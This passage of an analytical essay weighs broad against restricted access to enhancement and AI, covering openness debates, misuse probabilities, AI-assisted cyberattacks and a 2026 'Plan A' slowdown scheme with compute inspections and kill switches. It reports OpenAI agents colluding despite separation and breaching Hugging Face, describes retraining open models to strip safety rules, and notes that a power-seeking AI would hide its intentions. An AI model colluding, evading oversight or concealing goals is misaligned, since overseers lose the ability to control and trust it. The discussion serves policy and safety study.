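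Like height, the drug is at least partly a positional good, meaning that it is worth less to each person as others get it. A place at the front of a queue is purely positional, since not everyone can be first. A stronger immune system, by contrast, also protects other people, because its owner is less likely to infect them. Anomaly describes this example from Buchanan, who called benefits that grow as more people share an enhancement "network effects".

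Many enhancements combine both kinds of benefit. Suppose each extra point of ability raises a worker's pay by $200 because the worker produces more, and each point above the average rival adds another $300. The table shows how a drug that adds 10 points would change pay.

| | Nobody else takes the drug | Everyone else takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker takes it | $5,000 more | $2,000 more |
| Worker declines | No change | $3,000 less |

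When everyone takes the drug, each worker gains $2,000 instead of $5,000. The pressure to take it does not fall, because a worker who declines is still $5,000 worse off than one who accepts.

Buchanan thought governments would want to spread cognitive enhancement because a more productive population makes a country richer. Branford replies that this extra wealth may go mainly to employers and other owners, leaving workers with access to enhancement but little of the income from it. Branford concludes only that the value of enhancement depends on the society people live in. Similarly, giving laptops to a village without reliable electricity does little for its schools.

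This is a strong objection to the idea that equal access is enough for fairness, but it does not count against access as a protection from domination. Military and political power are largely positional. If every country has the same new weapon, none can use it to dominate the others, which is exactly what someone who fears domination wants from broad access. The world may or may not be safer with so many copies of the weapon.

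### Many AIs against one

Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued for broad access to AI when they founded OpenAI in 2015. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

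Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that they would be open source and that everyone could use them and adapt them without having to share the results. In its founding statement, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. This version of broad access included using AI, modifying it, and learning how to build it.

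Unlike most of Bostrom's reasons, this argument is about catastrophe. It has three premises: the defenders' AIs are about as strong as the attacker's, the defenders can act in time, and people can control the systems they use.

Defenders can have comparable strength without each matching the attacker, because many weaker systems can sometimes do together what one cannot. Suppose 1,000 defenders each have a 1% chance of spotting an attack. If those chances are independent, at least one defender will almost certainly spot it. But if all 1,000 run copies of the same model, they may overlook the same things, and the chance that any of them spots the attack could stay close to 1%. If everybody used one company's model, access would be broad, but the defenders would lack the variety that Altman's argument depends on.

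Defenders also need enough computing power, since a person running one copy of a leading model they downloaded can't match a company running a million. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading companies' own. That may be close enough if capabilities double once or twice a year, but not if they double every month.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to act in time. OpenAI took nearly a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it had access to AI, but it could not use the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible. The damage was limited, but in an attack that could kill many people within hours, a response several days later would be too late for most of the victims.

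The same incident is also evidence against assuming that people can control the systems they use. Musk wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, but OpenAI's agents worked together even though the company had tried to keep them apart. The case shows that having many AIs does not automatically make them restrain each other, though it does not show that AI guards would fail, since nobody had asked these agents to police one another. Giving everyone an AI does not protect them if it serves its own goals or the hidden goals of whoever trained it.

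The argument for broad access is strongest when gains are gradual, because defenders then have time to obtain similar systems and learn how to direct them. Even then, openness might let the least careful developer determine how fast development proceeds, as Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex.

### The 2026 open letter

American technology companies revived parts of this argument in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits based on safety concerns.

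Several of the letter's reasons are economic. Companies, universities and public bodies can adapt an open-weight model without paying to train their own, and can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work. Competition among developers lowers prices and spreads the gains widely. Customers can keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which began with programmers sharing code in the 1980s and now supports most of the internet.

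The letter's security argument begins with attackers, who already use advanced AI. Defenders therefore need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise their response. If anyone can inspect a model, more people can find its faults. Closed models can fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if the whole economy relies on a handful of them, each is a single point of failure.

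The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories do not explain which abilities, if any, would be too dangerous to publish. Their argument about attackers supports giving defenders access to strong models more directly than it supports publishing the weights, since a company could provide that access through its own service. Publication does have the advantage that defenders do not need the company's permission and the company cannot later withdraw the model.

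Many signatories also had money at stake. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lü (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more developers run their own models. Microsoft rents out computing power, and investment firms fund start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make most of their money from closed models, did not sign on the first day. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic was not on the list of 3 August. These interests are a reason to check the signatories' claims, although companies on both sides have them.

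Open weights let people use and modify a model, but do little to help them build one. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a leading model in the billions of dollars, and says that universities can hardly work with the systems their own research made possible. He proposes a publicly and charitably funded "research commons" with enough chips, models and staff to do advanced research in the open. He takes misuse seriously and does not want unconditional openness. But he thinks safety depends on correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly look for mistakes.

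OpenAI's 2026 incidents partly support this. Outside researchers found the agents' posts on a public wiki without needing the model's weights, so some of the benefits of openness can come from publishing evidence about a model instead of the model itself.

### Who has access now

AI reached mass adoption faster than the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But its users are probably still a small minority in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and income also affects access within each country. A $20 monthly subscription costs 0.3% of an $80,000 yearly income, but 12% of a $2,000 one.

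The price of AI is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has dropped by about 47% every three months, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), it has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

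In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall much faster on some tests than on others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold a year on a harder one.

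Falling prices bring a given ability within almost everyone's reach, but they don't give everyone the newest one. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. Someone who can afford only $6 has to wait two years. If that person needs advice about an illness, the problem is solved once the price falls. The wait is more serious if they are competing with someone who can pay $1,000, because at the recent pace of progress the richer competitor could by then use systems that handle tasks about 20 times as long.

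AI can be cheap without being open. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks falling prices make open models less of a threat to the leading companies, because their closed models are getting cheaper too. But people can also run capable open models themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. Anyone who owns such a card can use and modify one of these models, and no company can take it back.

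Access to embryo screening is narrow. In 2025 the American company Orchid charged about $2,500 to screen each embryo, so a couple with ten embryos would pay $25,000, plus the cost of IVF, which is usually well over $10,000 a round in the United States. Few parents use IVF, and only a minority of them select for intelligence.

Reading an embryo's DNA may keep getting cheaper, but each couple will still need a clinic, hormone treatment and a minor operation to collect the eggs, so embryo selection is unlikely to become cheap as quickly as AI has.

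## The argument against broad access

If one person can use a technology to do enormous damage before anyone can respond, its many well-meaning users may not be able to contain the few dangerous ones, which is what supporters of broad access expect them to do. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised this problem about human enhancement in 2008, and other writers have raised it about publishing powerful AI models.

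### Persson and Savulescu's five steps

Neither philosopher opposes enhancement in general. Savulescu had earlier argued that people have a moral obligation to provide enhancements that make lives significantly better. Their worry was about cognitive enhancement, which improves abilities such as memory and reasoning. Their argument has five steps:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
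2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a huge population will include some of them, unless moral enhancement improves people's motives on a very large scale.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
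5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse until effective moral enhancement is available.

*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) traces the problem to human evolution. For most of history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Human moral psychology is adapted to those conditions. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that during this century perhaps millions of people will gain comparable power through biology, AI or other technologies. They call the worst outcome "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

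### Whether harming is easier than helping

The philosopher John Harris, who supports cognitive enhancement, thought the first step was plainly false. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gave the example of an airline passenger who overpowered a bomber in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccination is an even larger example. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, and the number of lives saved has grown every year since vaccination eradicated it. Vaccines take a long time to develop, but so did modern guns, and both work quickly once people have them.

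Persson and Savulescu replied that such rescues are possible but rare, because a rescuer has to be in the right place when many lives are in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day, but few get the chance to save as many. A person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives by giving to effective charities over a lifetime, but this depends on extreme global inequality and on the work of the people who built the charities. Spreading a disease also takes less time and medical knowledge than preventing it. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country.

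Persson and Savulescu also argued more generally that a human life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. A killer takes away all the good in the victim's future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that future needs. Harris objected that someone could save the world in a moment by stopping the person about to destroy it. They replied that this would protect the world only until the next threat, whereas its destruction would be permanent.

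A general comparison of harming and helping explains well why destruction is often easy, but people can protect complex systems with guards, spare parts and repairs. Access should be judged by the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability given to everyone helps attackers or defenders more. This balance may differ between biology and computer security, and it can change as defences improve. The general comparison therefore can't show which capabilities are too dangerous to share.

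### One in a million

The third step has a simple mathematical form. If N people hold a capability and each has an independent chance p of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a million people hold a capability and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. The average number of misusers is one, but the chance is below 100% because some outcomes have two or more misusers and others have none.

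| Number of holders | Each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Broad access can therefore be dangerous even if almost everyone is trustworthy. To keep the chance of any misuse at 1% with a million holders, each holder's chance would have to be about one in 100 million. The danger also grows over time. If the 63% is a yearly chance, the chance of at least one misuse in five years is more than 99%.

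But misuse does not always cause a catastrophe, because attempts can fail. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the yearly chance that at least one of a million holders carries out a successful attack falls from 63% to 1%. Over 50 years the chance is still about 39%, so even a strong defence has to keep improving. Broad access may help it improve, since defenders get the capability too, but the formula leaves this out because it treats the success rate as fixed.

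The argument also assumes that each holder's chance of misuse stays the same however many others have the capability. A government or company that has it alone may be much more tempted to misuse it, because nobody could retaliate. If only five actors have the capability and each has a 20% chance of using it to dominate others, the chance that at least one does is 67%, slightly higher than for the million holders. The harm would also differ, since domination can last for generations.

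The assumption that holders act independently can also fail. A war or a political movement could prompt many people to attack at once. For the same average chance of misuse per person, this clustering means more years without any attack, but more attacks in the years when they occur.

Finally, people can cause disasters by mistake. Harris borrowed the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village would have global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. Harris used it to argue against moral enhancement, since kinder people can still be careless, but it also strengthens the case against broad access. If each of a million holders has a one in a million chance of deliberate misuse and a one in 100,000 chance of a disastrous mistake, disaster is almost certain.

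### Whether to slow down science

Harris read Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready. He objected, much as Bostrom does about AI, that people would die during the delay. Faster scientific progress might also lead to ways to deflect asteroids, stop new diseases or limit climate change, and no improvement in human motives would do that.

Another difficulty is that moral enhancement would need a lot of new science. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that cognitive enhancement might speed up the research Persson and Savulescu consider urgent. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

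Fenton also disputed how Persson and Savulescu weighed benefits against risks. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery that offers a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything, and thought it would be "almost crazy" to take part. The comparison assumes that life is already so good that science can add little. Fenton replied that this is false for the many people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Slower science could also cause the catastrophe that Persson and Savulescu fear, if human survival depended on quickly solving a problem such as climate change.

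In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu denied that they wanted to halt cognitive enhancement. They had said only that progress was worse in one respect, without judging whether it was worse overall. In a later paper they speculated that technological progress had been bad on the whole since the invention of weapons that could cause Ultimate Harm, and would remain so until people could handle them responsibly. But they also thought cognitive enhancement might be necessary to find a means of moral enhancement in time. They asked why people could not have both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the faster research going into the latter.

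Harris had already dismissed their caveat as disingenuous, because the 2008 paper also said that eliminating the risk would require universal moral enhancement alongside cognitive enhancement. The later reply is clearer, but it makes the argument less useful for policy. The argument supports changing what scientists work on first, but gives no rule for who should have a dangerous capability before moral enhancement is available.

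### Moral enhancement as a remedy

Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to resemble each other in their sense of justice. Education can teach people what is right, but people often fail to do what they know is right. A drug or genetic change might strengthen the motive to act on that knowledge. Persson and Savulescu admit that such methods are not close and may well come too late.

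Moral enhancement lowers p in the formula. If it made each of a million people ten times less likely to misuse a capability, the chance that at least one of them would misuse it would fall from 63% to 9.5%. But if nearly all the danger came from ten people, each with a 10% chance of misuse, the chance that at least one of them would act would be 65%. A voluntary programme that improved everyone else would barely change that, and the ten are probably the least likely to volunteer.

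Persson and Savulescu gave much the same reason in 2008 for making safe moral enhancement compulsory, like schooling. Harris objected that people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu answered that enhanced people would still act for reasons, just as very good people do now. Gibson says in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) that they later moved away from compulsion.

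Gibson suggests that a voluntary programme might work like vaccination. A disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, even if some people are not immune. Violent behaviour could die out the same way if it spreads from person to person. For example, if each violent person would otherwise draw in two others, making slightly more than half the population resistant would stop the spread. This might weaken a violent movement, but it would do less to stop someone who acts alone.

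Whoever ran the programme would also need power over everyone's motives. *Moral enhancement wont work* (2014) objects that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu think, the people designing the policy would be flawed too. A government that could adjust its citizens' dispositions might make them obedient rather than just, and so create the lasting tyranny that broad access is meant to prevent.

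### The least careful developer

The second part of the argument against broad access to AI does not depend on anyone wanting to do harm. In a 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines people in 1920 who fear that one country will get the atomic bomb first. They invent a version that anyone can build from car parts, and they send the instructions to every household. Nobody can now monopolise the bomb, but it explodes if the builder makes a mistake, and within a week it has destroyed the world.

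Alexander thought OpenAI made a similar error when it originally planned to share its work. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI system for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first and moves faster by skipping the tests. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers join his team and give it a large lead. If he publishes what they discover, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

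Alexander thought openness could prevent a monopoly only if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it. People would then have time to adjust their systems, and many of those systems would be similarly strong. If AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month, there would be little time in which everyone had a useful AI. If control is hard, it matters less who owns the first very powerful system, because the owner may not be able to direct it.

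He also doubted that a monopoly was as dangerous as OpenAI's founders feared, because governments can break up or regulate a company that becomes too powerful. A company could escape this only if its AI became strong enough to defeat the state before officials noticed, which would require a fast takeoff, where openness does not help. This argument underrates slower routes to domination. A government might not act against a company it depends on, or might misuse AI itself. Still, the essay was right that publishing everything helps careless developers as much as careful ones.

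### How openness tightens a race

Bostrom gave a longer analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected it to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, since more people could use existing techniques, but he worried about openness in the last stage before AI far exceeds human abilities.

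If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, so the leaders will probably be closer together. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test safety controls after the rest of the system is finished. With a year's lead, it can do this and still finish first, but with a month's lead, it has to choose between the controls and the lead. The same problem arises if the controls make the system perform worse, for instance by making it run 100 times slower.

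Having more rival developers also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate controls. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 96% with 30. This is the many-holders problem applied to developers instead of users.

Bostrom thought openness had the advantage of making it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI, but that it would also make worldwide coordination harder. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the chance of avoiding disaster falls as more independent actors acquire it. Having many AIs also doesn't guarantee that they would restrain one another, because developers who share code may end up with the same flaws in their systems.

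He did not recommend secrecy about everything, because different kinds of openness have different effects.

| What a developer shares | Likely effect, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, as long as it reveals little else |
| Goals, plans and how the organisation makes decisions | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Current abilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
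| Algorithms and source code | Mostly good early on, but dangerous if it tightens the final race |

A developer could in principle publish its research now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. But Bostrom noted that a promise of openness which the developer can withdraw does not assure anyone a share of the later benefits. Such an assurance would be valuable, because rivals who expect to share the gains even if they lose have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. A commitment to share income could therefore make a race safer, even where publishing code would make it more dangerous.

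Bostrom tentatively concluded that a tighter race would probably increase existential risk, but outside researchers who could examine leading systems might find faults their developers had overlooked. The analysis also depends on how close the race would be without openness. The leading AI companies keep most of their code secret and are still only months apart, so publishing it might shorten their leads by less than his examples suggest.

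### Alexander's revised view

Alexander returned to the question in August 2026, after the technology companies' open letter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he describes himself as neutral on open weights. He doubts they can last in the long run but does not want to spend political effort on banning them now.

He changed his mind partly because AI turned out to need so much computing power. In 2015 he had assumed that powerful AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading developer. Someone who downloads a model today can retrain it to ignore its safety rules, but Dr. Amoral would need a very large data centre as well as Dr. Good's files to build a better one.

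Alexander also relies on the gap between open and closed models, which he puts at about six months. If companies learn to make their closed models safe while open ones remain dangerous, people will have those months to prepare, with help from the safe models. But nobody yet knows how to reliably make closed models safe, so he sees little reason to single out open models as the main AI takeover threat.

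Alexander is more worried about people who misuse open models, but he expects smaller harms to prompt action before a catastrophe. If criminals used the models to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments would probably restrict them long before the internet collapsed. He makes a similar argument about biological attacks. These have usually failed, and the median attack on one list of those by non-state groups killed nobody. He argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks even two deaths from an AI-assisted attack would cause a panic and a ban.

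His strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no attempt between the time AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. The chance of this depends on how fast AI improves. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average. If effectiveness doubles every six months, the interval lasts four and a half years, and the chance that it passes without an attempt is about 11%. If effectiveness doubles every month, the interval lasts nine months and the chance is 69%.

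Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. Both claims are plausible, but a warning also has to lead to an effective response. A ban could stop developers from publishing stronger models, but it could not remove copies of models that people had already downloaded. It would therefore come in time only if the models already public were not capable of causing a catastrophe.

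He makes an exception for an AI that wants to take control, where he favours acting in advance. Such a system would try to hide its intentions until it was ready, so people could not count on a small attack as a warning.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

Hacking is the best current test of the offence-defence balance, because attackers and defenders both already use capable AI. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using tools that let AI agents carry out intrusions. Developers had made these tools so that organisations could test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers.

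The agents were faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. One of the tools was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. But the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although later tools might be harder to detect.

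These attacks support part of the case against broad access. Wide availability of capable models has helped attackers, including people who would otherwise have worked more slowly. But criminals can also use models whose weights are kept secret, because access to them is illegally resold. The harm so far is well short of catastrophic, and much of it occurred because organisations neglected protections they already had.

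AI helps defenders too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that people were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. Major companies were repairing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how defenders can use AI to strengthen their systems and detect threats.

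Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker may need only one way in. If a company secures each of its 1,000 computers with 99.9% reliability, the chance that at least one is open to attack is 63%. If AI helps raise that reliability to 99.999%, the chance falls to 1%. The same tools can make an organisation much safer if it uses them well, but leave a slower one more exposed than before.

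For now, attackers seem to have the advantage. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defence was not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker whose agent fails can try another target, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong computer may harm its own patients.

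Defenders may also have less time to prepare. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the test contained no planted flaw, and that the NCSC wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. If open models reach the same level six or seven months later, as their recent lag in hacking suggests, organisations have about that long to prepare for attackers who can run such a model without anyone's permission.

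The autumn attacks also test Alexander's prediction that smaller harms would lead to restrictions. They caused alarm and new official advice, but Congress has yet to pass a major AI law. Too little time has passed to refute him, though the lack of a law so far suggests that governments may tolerate a good deal of damage before they act.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The company announced the change in October, as fears grew that more independent AI systems would make hacking worse (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5%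 to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The model's failure rate on the test therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, so a model that becomes better at writing and testing code will probably become better at breaking it too. To remove the rest of the skill, a developer might have to make the model worse at work its customers value.

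Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found the company's account unusually frank for a product launch, but noted that outsiders could not check its figures until it published the weights. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can check the figures, but they can also retrain the model on the removed material. Removing the material should still protect better than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the skill back must supply the knowledge as well as undo the refusals. Removal would deter casual criminals more than well-funded groups.

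Removing data may work better for dangers that depend on rare, specialised facts, which a model is less likely to work out from its general skills. Moonshot's result does not test this, but it does show that a developer can make an open model somewhat less useful to attackers. The model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

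## Proposals that combine pacing with access

Proposals for both gradual gains and broad access in AI have to deal with a conflict between the two goals. A slowdown needs someone to enforce it, and a government that can stop every other developer from training a stronger system could also keep training its own. The slowdown may therefore create the monopoly that supporters of broad access fear. But if many companies and countries can build advanced AI, any of them may refuse to slow down.

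The most detailed proposal so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this strategy Plan A and recommends it, whereas the group's *AI 2027* was a prediction.

### Plan A

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research public, let several companies and countries reach similar levels of capability, and make the progress reversible in case the agreement fails. In the scenario, events go roughly as follows:

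1. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the winner offers China a joint slowdown. China accepts because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would gain from a tie.
2. The two governments send inspectors to the few companies and factories that design and make AI chips. They also find the existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.
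3. Data centres that serve customers stay private, but those that train new models have to publish their work. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should share "everything but the model weights".
4. Other companies and countries read the leaders' methods and catch up.
5. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems work on AI safety while people keep them inside guarded data centres.
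6. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that the systems are safe, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The proposal is meant to combine pacing with access by having the research published. In an August interview with the legal outlet Lawfare, Kokotajlo argued that regulators could see who was breaking the rules if everyone could see the training. Outside scientists could look for faults, and a company would find it much harder to give a popular chatbot a hidden political agenda. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep to themselves.

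Even during the slowdown, change would be faster than in any earlier period of history. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising another interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy that doubles roughly every year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces lost wages. A new law can take three years, during which the economy would grow eightfold, so these gains might be gradual enough for safety researchers but still too rapid for a parliament to keep up with.

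The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they do, there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers the alternatives worse. He has changed his mind about the first step and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too.

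### Hidden chips and spare chips

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors would find many of the others through sales records. The equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

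The group calculates that if a government hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. This is one reason Plan A has a time limit. Another is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be able to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find them all.

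A cheat also could not secretly train a leading model by combining many ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

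In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson is more worried about the chips that governments can trace. Under Plan A, developers hold back software improvements but keep adding chips, so the world has about 100 times as much AI computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040, an extreme case of a hardware overhang. Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood, because all of that computing power is available for a race if the agreement later breaks down.

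The severity of each problem depends on how much research speeds up with extra computing power. Davidson uses the group's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it would make research about three times as fast. The table starts with an explosion that would last one year with 2030 chips and shows how long it would last under other conditions, all else being equal.

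| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | Hidden project with 1.5% of the chips | Open race in 2033 | Open race in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 times | 7 years | 6 weeks | 4–5 days |
| 5 times | 19 years | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

If computing power matters a great deal, a cheat gains little from hidden chips, but the build-up is very dangerous. If it matters less, the build-up is safer, but a hidden project might succeed before 2040. The shortest time estimates are probably too short because, as one reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out, extra chips will not speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result.

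The hidden project would also benefit from everything the other developers published. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* therefore calls for most progress to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a small project could copy only the algorithms. A reader objected that researchers might still discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted the law to stop them from sharing such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to it if the drawbacks could be reduced.

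### Mutual destruction of data centres

To deal with the build-up, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction". Each new data centre would have a kill switch that the rival government could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize or destroy them. If the agreement failed, both countries would lose their new chips and be left with roughly what they had at the start.

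Davidson doubts this would work. The victim would have to detect the cheating and destroy the chips within days, before the cheat finished or copied its AI elsewhere. Fear of retaliation, which stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence, could here stop the victim from enforcing the agreement, because if China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A president who was unsure that AI was dangerous might prefer to race.

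Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without the kill switches but would be riskier. If the agreement collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. He thinks kill switches would be less likely than missile strikes to start a world war.

Davidson tentatively prefers the opposite approach, in which governments stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly. No stock of new chips would build up, and governments could still add chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy data centres they had already paid for. But software leaks more easily to hidden projects, and developers with fewer chips may rely on models that reason in an internal code people can't read. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer.

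He also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. The United States' share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% before the agreement to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also have learned the leading American methods. If the two countries then started racing, China would have a much better chance of winning.

### The power of the enforcers

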